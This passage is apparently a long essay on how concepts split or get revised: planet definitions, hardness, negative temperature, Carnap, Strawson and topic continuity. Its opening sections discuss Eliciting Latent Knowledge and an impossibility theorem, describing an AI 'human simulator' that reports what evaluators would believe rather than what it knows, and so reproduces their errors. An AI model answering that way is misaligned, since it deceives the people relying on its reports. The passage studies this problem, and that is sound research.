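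They compare two ways a trained *reporter*, the part that answers questions, might work. A *direct translator* finds the parts of the AI's model that correspond to human concepts and reads the answer from them. For example, the AI may represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator would find the diamond's position and pick the matching description. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

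If people can judge every training example correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answers throughout training. They differ only when the robber fools the camera, which is when the owner most needs the truth. A preference for simple reporters may not favour the translator, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The translator has to grow with the AI's model, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how complicated it could become, while the simulator can stay the same size.

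Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the correspondence between an AI's model and people's concepts *ontology identification* when the AI works by inference in a probabilistic model. One proposed solution would let people adopt whatever changes to their own model most improved its predictions. Christiano and colleagues reply that the best-predicting model might contain nothing that stands for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could not use it to answer questions about either. They find it helpful to picture an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, but they consider that case unlikely. They worry more about models whose workings match no concept that people would recognise.

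"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" restricts the problem to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A complete solution would therefore still leave "Is Pluto a planet?" unsettled. A direct translator answers by translating what the AI knows into a human's model of the world, and readers in 1990 and 2010 had different models.

Bengio and colleagues think their design solves part of the problem, because the Explainer has to state its latent variables in ordinary language and the Predictor has to assign them consistent probabilities. They concede that the system might also have internal representations it could not express in sentences. If its most accurate concepts were among these, checking its sentences would not reveal them.

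### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalise part of this problem. They call an answer *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most probable. They compare an honest AI with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer its evaluator would believe. This generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

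Suppose a software engineer trains an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct. If the engineer makes mistakes that follow a pattern the AI can learn, under the theorem's conditions a fully capable AI will reproduce them, because that earns the highest score. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would miss a subtle bug elsewhere, the honest AI and the simulator earn the same score, so a training method that doesn't favour one equally capable system over another may produce either. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty.

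The second result shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It does not cover methods that examine an AI's internal workings or otherwise favour an honest system. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to systems like Scientist AI as well as to agents. But Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the correct posterior minimises, so in the ideal case their method would distinguish between honest and dishonest systems. It is still unknown whether anyone can build such an objective for facts that nobody observes.

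Both results assume that the developers and the AI use the same variables, and that every question clearly picks out one of them. Friedl and colleagues set differences of ontology aside, so the difficulty they prove would remain even if an AI shared all our concepts. They ask what an honest answer would be when a question's variable corresponds to nothing in the AI's model. Their definition gives no answer in that case, because the AI would have no most probable value to report. A modern chemist faces the same situation when asked how much phlogiston a piece of charcoal contains, and can honestly reply that there is no such substance.

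## Concepts that split when applied to new conditions

A word can acquire several meanings without a new theory or a committee's decision. The philosopher Mark Wilson argues that this often happens when people apply a word to new materials or conditions. They work out new ways of deciding whether the word applies, and these may give different results from the old ways. Each local use then has its own rules, and speakers may not notice the difference. Wilson made this case in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) and at length in *Wandering Significance* (2006).

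Brandom (2007), in *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, explains the idea with "weight", which can mean mass, the pull of gravity, or what an astronaut in orbit lacks. On the ground, these meanings seldom give different answers. But 400 km up, a 70 kg astronaut still has a mass of 70 kg, gravity pulls on her about 89% as hard as on the ground, and a bathroom scale under her feet reads zero. She has therefore lost none of her weight, about 11% of it, or all of it, depending on which meaning is used.

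### The islanders and the aeroplane

In his 1982 paper, Wilson imagines islanders who have a word for birds and have never seen anything else fly. If they first see a bomber in the air, they call it a bird and go on calling aeroplanes birds. If the bomber crashes unseen and they later find the crew living in the wreck, they call it a house and do not count it as a bird.

In both versions, the islanders believe they are using their old word in its old meaning. Wilson argues that nothing in their earlier usage favoured one outcome over the other. "Feathered animal" and "thing that flies" had applied to the same creatures, so nobody had needed to choose between them until the aeroplane arrived, and how the islanders happened to encounter it determined which meaning they followed. Milkov (2010), in *Mark Wilson, Wandering Significance*, quotes Wilson's view that much of a language's potential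 usage is "currently formless", because speakers have not settled how to use their words in situations they rarely encounter.

A supporter of the causal theory of reference could reply that the islanders' word had always named a kind of animal, so anyone who calls the aeroplane a bird is mistaken. The reply would be convincing if the islanders withdrew the word on learning that the aeroplane was a machine. But the creatures they had named were both animals and flying things, and the theory has difficulty explaining which of these kinds the word referred to. This is known as the qua problem. Some philosophers think instead that the islanders' later use helps determine what the word meant all along.

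If Wilson is right, an AI that had read everything the islanders wrote before the bomber arrived could not find out whether their word "bird" applied to aeroplanes. Answering with a probability of 0.5 would be misleading, as it would be for Newton's "mass".

### Is rubber harder than lead?

Hardness is roughly a material's resistance to being dented, scratched or squeezed out of shape. Engineers test it in several ways. Polymer Service Merseburg's *Mobile Hardness Measurement* describes a rebound test, in which a weight with a diamond tip or steel ball falls from a set height and the tester calculates hardness from how far it bounces back. The table compares lead with a springy rubber, like that in a bouncing ball.

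| Test | Harder material |
|---|---|
| Press a steel ball into the surface and measure how deep it goes while the force is still on | Lead |
| Press the ball in, remove it and measure the dent it leaves | Rubber |
| Drop a weight and measure how high it bounces | Rubber |
| Draw a fingernail across the surface and look for a scratch | Rubber |

Rubber dents easily but springs back, whereas lead resists more but stays dented. The dent's depth under load mostly reflects the material's stiffness, and the dent left afterward reflects how well the material resists permanent damage. Both are reasonable meanings of "hard", so two people can disagree about which material is harder without either having made a measuring error.

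Tests can also give conflicting results for metals. In *Effect of hardness on three very different forms of wear*, Gore and Gates (1997) used indentation to measure the hardness of materials ranging from aluminium to tungsten carbide, then rubbed sand against them. Harder materials generally wore away less. But tool steels and white cast irons that contained coarse, hard carbide particles lasted longer than more uniform materials of similar hardness. A likely reason is that indentation measures the average hardness of the particles and the softer metal around them, while the particles protect the surface from the sand.

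Scratching is a suitable hardness test for brittle materials and pressing for soft ones, but some materials in between allow both. Brandom adds that someone who extends the methods for brittle materials to such a sample may rank its hardness differently from someone who starts with the methods for soft ones. He concludes that there may be no straightforward fact about which of two samples is harder.

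### Hotter, but with a lower temperature

Temperature splits in a way that physicists can derive exactly. They define a body's temperature *T* by

1/*T* = d*S*/d*E*,

where *E* is its energy and *S* its entropy. The entropy is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is a constant and *W* is the number of ways of arranging the body's parts that give the same total energy. In an ordinary body, extra energy gives the atoms more ways to move. Entropy therefore rises with energy, and the temperature is positive.

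Some atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets. Suppose each of *N* nuclei in a magnetic field can point along the field, with energy 0, or against it, with energy ε. If *n* of them point against it, the total energy is *n*ε, and the number of arrangements is

*W* = *N*! / (*n*! (*N* − *n*)!).

Turning one more nucleus against the field adds energy ε and multiplies *W* by (*N* − *n*)/(*n* + 1), which is almost (*N* − *n*)/*n* when the numbers are large. Taking logarithms gives

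1/*T* = (*k*/ε) ln((*N* − *n*)/*n*).

The logarithm is positive when fewer than half the nuclei point against the field, zero at exactly half, and negative above half. With 100 nuclei, there are 100 arrangements with one nucleus against the field and 4,950 with two, so adding energy increases the entropy. But there are 4,950 arrangements with 98 against the field and only 100 with 99, so adding energy here reduces the entropy, and the temperature is negative. This can happen only because the nuclei have a maximum energy, unlike freely moving atoms, which can always move faster.

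Now let the nuclei, at temperature *T*<sub>A</sub>, touch a body at temperature *T*<sub>B</sub>. If a small amount of heat *q* passes from the nuclei to the body, the total entropy changes by

Δ*S* = −*q*/*T*<sub>A</sub> + *q*/*T*<sub>B</sub>.

Heat flows in the direction that increases total entropy. If nuclei at −300 kelvin pass 3 joules of heat to a body at 300 kelvin, the nuclei and the body each gain 0.01 joules per kelvin of entropy. Both gain entropy whenever the nuclei's temperature is negative and the body's is positive, so heat flows from the nuclei even to a body at a million kelvin.

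The nuclei are therefore hotter than the body in the sense that they give it heat, although −300 is a lower temperature than 300. From coldest to hottest, temperatures run from just above zero to infinity, and then from minus infinity to just below zero. Physicists who want a number that always rises with hotness can use −1/*T*.

Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced such a state in 1951. They reversed the magnetic field around a lithium fluoride crystal too quickly for the nuclei to follow, which left most of them pointing against it. The rest of the crystal stayed at about room temperature, so the question "What is the temperature of the crystal?" briefly had two answers.

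Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert argued in 2014 for another definition of entropy, under which temperature is never negative. Critics replied that the resulting temperature does not reliably predict which way heat will flow. For ordinary bodies, the two definitions give practically the same temperature, so there is no need to choose between them.

### Planets beyond the Solar System

The 2006 definition of "planet" applies only to bodies that orbit the Sun. In the Solar System, every large body other than the Sun orbits either the Sun or a planet, and none is massive enough for nuclear fusion. Around other stars, astronomers have found bodies that do not fit this pattern.

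A body more than about 13 times as massive as Jupiter can fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Astronomers usually call it a *brown dwarf* if it is too light to shine by fusing ordinary hydrogen, as stars do. The exact limit depends on what the body is made of. Jagadeesh, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane*, also note a suggestion that bodies formed in the same way as giant planets can exceed this limit. Such a body could count as a brown dwarf by its mass and a planet by its origin.

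The IAU has a separate working definition for planets outside the Solar System. *Characterization of the Stabilized Nulling Interferometry Testbed PERSÉE* (Lozi, 2012) quotes an early version, which required a planet to orbit a star or the remains of one. The version adopted in 2018 and published in 2022 also allows planets to orbit brown dwarfs, but requires the central body to be at least about 25 times as massive as the planet. In 2024, Jean-Luc Margot and colleagues proposed a simpler definition, based mainly on mass, that also covers bodies with no orbit. The table applies all three definitions to invented cases.

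| Body | Early IAU version | Current IAU version | Margot's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| As massive as Jupiter, orbiting a lone brown dwarf of 50 Jupiter masses | Not a planet | Planet | Planet |
| As massive as Jupiter, orbiting a lone brown dwarf of 20 Jupiter masses | Not a planet | Not a planet | Planet |
| As massive as Jupiter, ejected from its system | Not a planet | Not a planet | Planet |
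| 15 Jupiter masses, orbiting a star | Not a planet | Not a planet | Not a planet |

Under both versions of the IAU definition, a planet that another body's gravity throws out of its system stops being a planet, although its mass and composition stay the same. Jagadeesh and colleagues would also count free-floating bodies as planets. Astronomers have found candidate pairs of Jupiter-mass objects that orbit each other but no star. These objects may be the smallest that can form in the way brown dwarfs do.

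A body reported in July 2026 is even harder to name. According to National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026), a brown dwarf takes about 5,000 years to orbit the star CD-35 2722, and a gaseous body almost as large as Jupiter orbits the brown dwarf every 171 days. The smaller body could count as a planet under the IAU's working definition if the brown dwarf is at least 25 times as massive. It also resembles a moon because it orbits something that itself orbits a star, although moons normally orbit planets or smaller bodies. Better measurements could establish the mass ratio, but not which resemblance should decide the name.

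### One patchwork or several concepts?

Some philosophers want scientists to give up words with several related meanings, because they cause misunderstandings and pointless disputes. Haueis (2021), in *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts*, defends such words. He describes their meanings as patchworks of local uses, or *patches*. Each patch involves a scale, a technique, a range of things to which people apply the word, and a property they want to pick out. He considers a patchwork concept legitimate if

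- the techniques give reliable results,
- the things in each range are similar enough to treat together, and
- the properties help to describe, classify or explain how those things behave.

Pressing a ball into ordinary steel and measuring the dent meets these conditions. The results are repeatable, such steels deform in similar ways, and the size of the dent helps an engineer predict whether a part will withstand a load. The same test works badly on springy rubber. Rubber of this kind keeps hardly any dent, so the test cannot be used to distinguish one rubber from another. Haueis's conditions therefore rule out extending a word to some new cases, without requiring every use of the word to measure the same thing.

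The current definition of planets around other stars keeps the requirement that a planet must have cleared its neighbourhood, but Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that astronomers cannot yet observe whether such a planet has done so. Mass is often easier to estimate, so a definition based on it does better on Haueis's first condition.

A critic could object that "hardness" is several concepts that share a word. Brandom answers a similar charge against "weight" by arguing that people can draw some of the same conclusions from any two uses of "weight", unlike "bank", whose two meanings are unrelated. The uses of "hardness" are related too, since they all concern resistance to some mechanical force. But that does not explain why scientists should keep one word for all of them, a question Novick and Haueis (2021) raise in *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*.

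Engineers already partly follow the critic's advice by writing the name of the scale beside the number. A good knife blade measures about 60 on the Rockwell C scale and car tyre rubber measures about 60 on the Shore A scale, but people who know the scales don't think the two are equally hard.

How well one test's results predict another's is a better guide to whether the tests measure the same concept than the word they share. Conversion tables between hardness scales work well for many steels, but Polymer Service Merseburg warns of large errors for cold-worked and high-alloy steels and advises converting only within a specific group of materials. It therefore makes sense to treat hardness as one concept with several tests for ordinary steels. The critic has the better case for steel and rubber together, since a result on one scale may be a poor predictor of the result on the other.

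It is unclear how far Wilson's account extends beyond such examples. Most of them come from physics, engineering and applied mathematics, and Milkov thinks the project would be more convincing if Wilson confined it to those fields. Brandom suggests that any descriptive concept might split if people applied it to unusual enough cases or demanded precise enough measurements. "Planet" fits that suggestion, because its uses diverged further as astronomers found thousands of new planetary systems. But a word that nobody has tested in these ways may still have one use that serves everyone.

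### What the question has to specify

"Which of these two samples is harder?" may have no single answer until the questioner specifies a method, such as rebound or indentation. The scale of the test can also matter. In a tool steel, a fine diamond tip pressed into one carbide particle gives a higher value than a large ball pressed into hundreds of particles and the metal between them. Temperature can matter too, since many plastics that are stiff in a cold room are soft in boiling water.

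An AI does not need all these details for every question. If a user asks whether diamond is harder than lead, it can answer yes, because diamond is harder by any ordinary test. For rubber and lead, where the tests disagree, it should name the test or ask which one the user means. It should not pool the four results in the table into a probability of 0.75 that rubber is harder, for the same reason that it should not pool old and new claims about Pluto.

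As with "gene", the date of a text does little to show which use of "hard" its author meant, but it can show which conditions the author could have had in mind. A physics textbook from 1930 might state that heat always flows from a higher temperature to a lower one. This is still correct for bodies with positive temperatures, which the author was writing about. It doesn't always hold when negative temperatures are included, since nuclei at −300 kelvin give heat to a body at 300 kelvin. A system that learned from the book should keep the claim and record the conditions in which it holds.

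## Replacing a term with a sharper one, and whether that changes the subject

Two engineers who disagree about whether rubber is harder than lead can drop the word "harder" and compare readings on a named scale. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing inexact terms in this way and called the method *explication*. Explication makes a question easier to answer, but another philosopher, Peter Strawson, objected that it may end up answering a different question.

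### Carnap's procedure

Carnap set out the method in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Koch (2021), in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, quotes his aim of turning "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one", or replacing the inexact concept with the exact one.

Carnap began by clarifying which use of the inexact term he had in mind, with examples and informal explanations. "Salt", for instance, means one thing in a kitchen and covers a large class of compounds in chemistry, so nobody can make the word exact before choosing between them. The next step is to propose an exact term. Carnap did not think a proposal could be strictly right or wrong, because an inexact term leaves nothing definite for it to match. He asked how satisfactory it was, by four tests:

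- *Similarity*: the new term should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one, although large differences are allowed.
- *Exactness*: clear rules should state when the new term applies.
- *Fruitfulness*: the new term should fit in with other precise concepts and, as Thomasson explains, help scientists to formulate many universal laws.
- *Simplicity*: the new term should be as simple as the other three tests allow.

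Carnap gave the example of replacing "warm" with the more precise "temperature". Most things that feel warmer do have a higher temperature, though a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. The new term doesn't match the old one exactly, but it lets physicists state how a gas's pressure depends on its temperature, which they could not do with "warm". Carnap also thought zoologists were right to replace the everyday word "fish" with a narrower concept that excludes whales. Animals in the narrower class have more in common, so zoologists can make more generalizations about them.

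### A formula for clearing an orbit

The IAU's 2006 definition gives no measure of how thoroughly a planet must have cleared its orbit. Under the criterion Margot proposed in 2015, a planet must be heavy enough to clear its orbit within the lifetime of its star.

Each time a small object passes a large body, the large body's gravity slightly raises or lowers the energy of the object's orbit. The changes go in both directions, so they add up like a random walk, in which getting twice as far takes about four times as many steps. The time needed to clear the zone is therefore

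*t* = *P* (δ/*D*)²,

where *P* is the time for one orbit, δ is the change in energy that takes an object out of the zone, and *D* is the typical change per orbit. *D* is proportional to the large body's mass. A heavier body also has a wider zone to clear, but δ grows only with the cube root of the mass, so heavier bodies clear their zones faster. Bodies far from the star take longer because each orbit takes longer.

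For the Earth, *t* is about 1.3 million years. Setting *t* to 10 billion years, roughly the Sun's total lifetime, gives the smallest mass that can clear a given orbit. Margot divides a body's actual mass by this minimum and calls the result Π. In the Solar System,

Π = 807 *m* / *a*<sup>9/8</sup>,

where *m* is the body's mass in Earth masses and *a* is its average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1. A body passes the test if Π is greater than 1.

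The Earth has *m* = 1 and *a* = 1, so its Π is 807. Pluto has *m* = 0.0022 and *a* = 39.5. Since 39.5<sup>9/8</sup> is about 62.5, Pluto's Π is 807 × 0.0022 / 62.5, or about 0.03. Pluto would need more than a trillion years to clear its zone.

### How the formula does on the four tests

Similarity depends on which meaning Carnap's first step picked out. Margot set out to make the IAU's third condition exact, and his formula matches it very closely, because the eight planets pass and the other bodies that orbit the Sun fail. Someone who wanted an exact version of the 1990 textbook's "planet" would object that Pluto fails. A planetary scientist who counts large moons as planets would object to many more exclusions. The formula also departs slightly from the IAU's wording, because it tests whether a planet could clear its neighbourhood, not whether it has, so a planet keeps its status when stray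 asteroids enter its zone.

The formula does well on exactness, although Margot had to choose the width of the zone and the time allowed. Allowing only a tenth of the star's lifetime would raise the minimum mass about sixfold. None of the bodies he considered would change category, because the lowest Π among the planets is 54, for Mars, and the highest among the rest is 0.04, for Ceres.

The result on fruitfulness is mixed. Margot points out that all bodies with a Π of at least 1 are round. This is the kind of general statement Carnap wanted, and it makes the IAU's separate condition about roundness unnecessary. Margot also suggests that the gap between Mars and Ceres may reveal something about how planets form. But Π is of little use to a geologist who wants to explain volcanoes. It also has not yet separated planets from non-planets outside the Solar System, because all 5,454 objects that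 Margot could classify there passed. Many of them were unconfirmed candidates, and he notes that current telescopes may miss the bodies that would fail.

The formula needs only the mass of the star, the mass of the body and the size or period of its orbit. Astronomers can usually estimate all three soon after a discovery.

### A simpler definition by mass

Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, propose two definitions that would cover all planetary systems. One keeps the test of whether a body can clear its orbit. The other drops the formula. As UBC Science's *What exactly is a planet?* gives it, a planet is a body that

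- orbits one or more stars, brown dwarfs or stellar remnants,
- is more massive than 10<sup>23</sup> kg, and
- is less massive than 13 Jupiters.

Mercury has about three times the minimum mass, and Pluto has about an eighth of it. The mass limits and the formula therefore give the same eight planets in the Solar System, but they could classify a body differently if it were in another orbit.

| Body | Π | Planet by the 2015 formula? | Planet by the 2024 mass limits? |
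|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 807 | Yes | Yes |
| Mercury | 130 | Yes | Yes |
| Pluto | 0.03 | No | No |
| Mercury, if it were in Pluto's orbit | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Pluto, if it were in the Earth's orbit | 1.8 | Yes | No |

The mass limits are simpler, but they separate the Solar System's planets from its dwarf planets less widely than the formula does. Mercury is about 20 times as massive as Eris, the heaviest known dwarf planet, whereas the Π of Mars is more than 1,000 times that of Ceres. A newly discovered body could therefore fall close to the lower mass limit more easily than to a Π of 1.

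To check their categories impartially, Margot and colleagues ran a program that sorts items into groups with similar values. When they gave it the orbital distances of 35 large bodies, it put the moons in one group and everything that orbits the Sun in another. When they gave it the Π of the 18 that orbit the Sun, it separated the eight planets from the rest. The program divided the numbers impartially, but the researchers had chosen which numbers to give it. Moons orbit much closer to their planets than planets do to the Sun, so sorting by orbital distance was likely to separate them. If the researchers had used surface composition, the Moon might have been grouped with Mercury.

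They have a better argument against counting moons as planets. Jupiter's moon Io has active volcanoes because Jupiter's gravity squeezes and stretches it, and it would not have them if it orbited the Sun. What a body orbits can therefore matter even to a geologist, which weakens the claim by Metzger's group that orbits are a poor basis for classification.

Ober reported that Margot would present the proposal at the IAU's General Assembly in August 2024. The 2006 definition still stands, so both 2024 definitions remain reformed senses.

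### Having a language model apply a definition

A system that answers questions with a revised term has to be able to apply the new definition. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, tried this with the IAU's definition of "planet" and the philosopher Sally Haslanger's 2000 definition of "woman", which she designed to serve feminist aims. Roughly, her definition counts someone as a woman if society subordinates them because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction.

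Allen gave a language model the definition and the name and description of an item in Wikidata, a free online database. The model had to write an argument that the item fitted the definition, then answer "positive" or "negative". Allen took positive examples from the database's own class for the concept and negative examples from a broader class, and compared the model's answers with the database. He reports that the model could classify well and that its arguments helped reveal faults in the definitions or the data.

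Agreement with Wikidata doesn't reliably show how well the model applied a *revised* definition, because Wikidata reflects how its editors use a word, and a revision is supposed to differ from ordinary use. If the database lists a planet of another star as a planet, a model that follows the IAU's 2006 text will disagree, because that text covers only bodies that orbit the Sun. Haslanger's definition adds another difficulty, because a short description of a person seldom indicates whether society subordinates them. Allen told the model to answer "negative" when it lacked information, so a "negative" could mean either that the definition excluded someone or that the description was too short. A system that reports probabilities would need to distinguish the two cases.

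This was an early result, and newer models would probably follow definitions more reliably, but it would still be unclear what to compare them with. Allen (2024) developed the method into a version of Carnap's 1955 thought experiment, in which a robot is given a definition and asked whether it applies to a described individual. Other researchers have used language models to study existing usage. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (Haket and Daniels, 2025) maps how uses of "planet" cluster in different contexts. *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* (Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, 2024) suggests using models to expose biases in the typical examples people associate with a concept. Both methods would help more with Carnap's first step, clarifying the old term, than with applying its replacement.

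### Strawson's objection

Strawson published his objection in 1963. He accepted that scientists need exact terms, but he thought philosophical problems usually concern the concepts people use outside science. He wrote that giving an exact scientific term to someone puzzled by an everyday concept is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

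Koch reads this as a disagreement about what philosophy is for. Strawson thought philosophers should describe the rules that speakers already follow, as grammarians do. Carnap thought of concepts as tools and saw no reason to keep a poor one. On this reading, Strawson would have had no complaint against Margot, who was writing for astronomers, but he would have objected if somebody used Margot's formula to explain what people outside astronomy mean by "planet".

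Philosophers now worry about a broader version of the objection, which applies to *conceptual engineering* in general, the assessment and deliberate improvement of concepts or word meanings. Kocurek, in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. Revising a concept always means replacing it with a different one.
2. Replacing a concept changes the topic.
3. Changing the topic is bad.
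4. Therefore, revising concepts is bad.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to defend conceptual engineering has to deny at least one of the first three claims.

### Is a revised concept a different concept?

Functional accounts deny premise 1. According to Michael Prinzing and others, a concept's identity depends on its function, so its extension can change while the concept stays the same. Haslanger argues that "family" now covers more kinds of household than it did some decades ago but still serves the same function of helping people keep track of how domestic life is organised. Amie Thomasson likewise treats a concept's function as a guide to how far a revision can go.

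This works well for "hypertension" if the word's purpose is to identify people whose blood pressure is worth investigating and treating. In that case, the 2017 guideline changed the threshold so that the concept could serve the same purpose better.

People can describe a concept's function broadly or narrowly, which makes it hard to tell whether the function has changed. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, points out that in 1952 people used "family" to keep track of domestic life under laws and customs centred on marriage between a man and a woman. If the description of that function includes those laws and customs, the function has changed, and so has the concept; otherwise the function has stayed the same. She finds nothing in our evidence that settles which description is right. "Planet" raises a similar problem, because astronomers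 who study orbits use it for one purpose and geologists who study surfaces use it for another.

The philosopher Sarah Sawyer denies premise 1 for a different reason. She thinks that what a concept refers to in the world fixes its content, and that a revision changes only people's beliefs about that thing. Her reply depends on the term referring to the same thing throughout, which is plausible for "water" but much less so for "planet" or Newton's "mass".

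### Does a different concept mean a different topic?

Herman Cappelen accepts that revision produces a new meaning but denies premise 2. He argues that topics are coarser than extensions, so a term can change its extension and still be about the same topic. His evidence comes from how we report speech. Suppose one person calls Serena strong compared with other tennis players, and another calls her strong compared with celebrities. They apply different standards, but we can correctly report that both said Serena is strong. Cappelen concludes that if they said the same thing, they were talking about the same topic.

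Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, names Tim Sundell among several philosophers who have replied that such reports are too unstable to help much, since two speakers can count as having said the same thing for one purpose but not for another. She had earlier illustrated the point with two definitions of torture that Sundell and David Plunkett discussed in 2013. The United Nations definition covers inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish someone. A 2002 memo from the US Department of Justice required pain as severe as that of organ failure, lasting damage or death. If a prisoner's organs failed under interrogation, reports by both bodies could state that he was tortured. A journalist could say that the reports agree, or could stress that the American definition counts his treatment as torture only because his organs failed.

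Cappelen accepts that judgements about topics vary with context and that people can dispute them. But if people can always dispute these judgements, we cannot use them to show that a particular revision kept to the topic.

Tristram McPherson and Plunkett build this variation into their account. As Belleri describes it, people who ask whether a revision keeps the topic may care about any of several things:

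- whether speakers can still communicate without confusion,
- whether the revised term still stands for what mattered to them in the old one, and
- whether competent speakers can still draw the usual inferences.

The speakers' interests determine how much weight each of these has. The account would explain why an astronomer who studies orbits sees the 2006 definition of "planet" as a small adjustment, while a geologist who studies Pluto sees it as a change of topic. But it can't be used to decide whether the topic has changed until someone specifies the interests, so it is more useful for explaining why disputes last than for settling them.

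Belleri argues that the exchange keeps repeating itself for a similar reason. If two people say that the leaves are green, one meaning olive and the other laurel green, they are talking about the same thing in a loose sense but not in a strict one. Defenders of conceptual engineering appeal to the loose sense of "subject", and their critics can always answer with the strict one. She thinks critics should say in advance which sense they mean.

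Kocurek also denies premise 2, but he does not need topics to be coarse. He asks what people are replacing and what question they are discussing. One question at the IAU's 2006 meeting was what "planet" should mean. A new meaning for "planet" answered that question, so proposing one could not change the topic. If astronomers had instead asked what to call the old meaning, "classical planet" would have been on topic, but a new meaning for "planet" would not.

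We can still criticize poor definitions if we accept Kocurek's reply, because an answer can be on topic and still be bad. For example, suggesting a restaurant that is closed is a bad answer to the question of where to have dinner, but it is on topic.

This defense of revision works only when the question is about how to use a word. Kocurek compares an astronomer at the IAU who asks "What is a planet?" with a child who asks a friend the same question while filling in a worksheet. The astronomer is opening a debate about what to count as a planet, but the child wants to know about planets in the current sense, so a new definition would not answer the child's question. People who ask an AI questions are usually in the child's position.

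### Is it bad to change the topic?

Viktoria Knoll accepts that conceptual engineers change the topic but denies premise 3, because the new topic may be better than the old one. Chemists stopped asking how much phlogiston a metal contains and began asking how much oxygen it takes up, and few people regret the change. Jennifer Nado also allows a change of subject, as long as the new concept serves enough of the purposes people had for the old one.

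Belleri argues that a change of subject need not interrupt an inquiry. She calls an inquiry *semantically conservative* if it leaves no room for changing the meanings of its key words. For example, a biologist counting the fish in a lake wants to know how many there are in the accepted sense of "fish". An inquiry is *semantically progressive* if the people conducting it are open to revising their terms, as the astronomers were in 2006. A progressive inquiry remains the same inquiry as long as they aim to answer the question it began with, even if the answer uses a word in a new sense.

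Belleri admits that a revision can go too far even then. Someone who revises "fish" while investigating whether whales are fish may lose track of what they were asking, and would do better to ask whether whales breathe through gills. If "phlogiston" turns out to refer to nothing, researchers should stop asking whether phlogiston is toxic. She offers no general rule for telling when a question survives the revision, and expects people to decide case by case.

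Koch would stop asking about topics. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether there is good reason to revise a concept and whether to keep the old word for the new one. Keeping the word shows which concept the new one is meant to replace, but people who know only the old sense may misunderstand. A new word avoids that confusion, but readers may not realise that it replaces an old one. Margot's group kept "planet", while Benzer introduced a new word, "cistron", for the gene as a unit of function.

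### On topic, but still no answer

*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) argues that a deeper objection survives these replies, namely that a revision may fail to solve the original problem even if it does not change the subject. It also proposes its own response to this objection and to the related worry that conceptual engineers answer questions nobody was asking.

An example from Belleri shows why keeping to the topic might not be enough. Erika asks whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. At first she takes free will to be the ability to have acted otherwise. During her research she decides that a better definition is being the sole source of one's own actions, and she concludes that free will is compatible with determinism. Even if she has been talking about free will throughout, someone who wanted to know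 whether they could ever have acted otherwise still doesn't have an answer.

The deeper objection matters more than Strawson's for a question-answering system, because users want to know whether what they asked about is true, not just to get an answer on the same topic.

### Answering "Is *x* an *F*?" with a revised *F*

Suppose a system has a revised meaning of *F* available, and a user asks whether *x* is an *F*. The table shows what each account would imply.

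| Account | When the revised meaning can be used |
|---|---|
| Strawson | For scientific questions, but not to explain an everyday concept |
| Haslanger, Prinzing, Thomasson | If it does the job for which people need the word |
| Cappelen | If people would report the old and new claims as saying the same thing |
| McPherson and Plunkett | If it preserves what matters to the people in the conversation |
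| Kocurek | If the user is asking what to count as an *F* |
| Belleri (2021) | If the user's inquiry is open to changing what *F* means |
| Knoll | If the new question is a better one, and the system accepts that it is new |

Kocurek's and Belleri's accounts are the easiest to apply to a single question, because they depend on what the user is trying to do. A user who writes "Should we count Pluto as a planet?" is probably asking Kocurek's practical question. The system should respond with the arguments on each side rather than a probability, since there is no fact to assign a probability to until someone specifies what the definition should be for. "Is Pluto a planet?" is usually a request for information, but the wording is not a reliable guide, since someone protesting the 2006 vote might ask the same thing.

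None of the accounts justifies merging the old and new claims into one statement-variable. Cappelen may be right that the 1990 and 2010 textbooks share a topic, but that at most justifies showing a user both claims together, not combining the evidence for them.

The objection is much weaker where the old term's meaning did not settle the question. Belleri mentions a reply that draws on Haslanger's view that everyday concepts are vague: in such cases, there may be no fixed subject to change. For example, the 2006 definition does not apply to a body with the mass of Mercury that orbits another Sun-like star at Pluto's distance, and everyday usage hardly settles whether it is a planet. A new definition can fill that gap without contradicting anyone. The system's choice of definition would still matter, because the body is too light to be a planet under the 2015 formula but heavy enough under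 the 2024 mass limits.

Pluto is different because it definitely counted as a planet under the older meaning of the word. A system can tell a reader of the 1990 textbook that Pluto has a Π of 0.03, but that figure does not show that the author was wrong to call it a planet.

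## Original and evolving meaning in law

When a case depends on what an old word means, judges have to choose a meaning and cannot leave open whether a new definition changes the subject. Because that choice can decide which side loses, courts have had to state and defend rules about when to follow a word's original sense and when to follow its present one.

### Why an old text might keep its meaning

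In the United States, *originalists* think courts should follow the original meaning of the Constitution. Solum (2015), in *The Fixation Thesis*, divides this view into two claims. The *fixation thesis* is that a provision's content is set when the provision is drafted and ratified, and does not change afterwards. The *constraint principle* is that judges and officials should follow that content.

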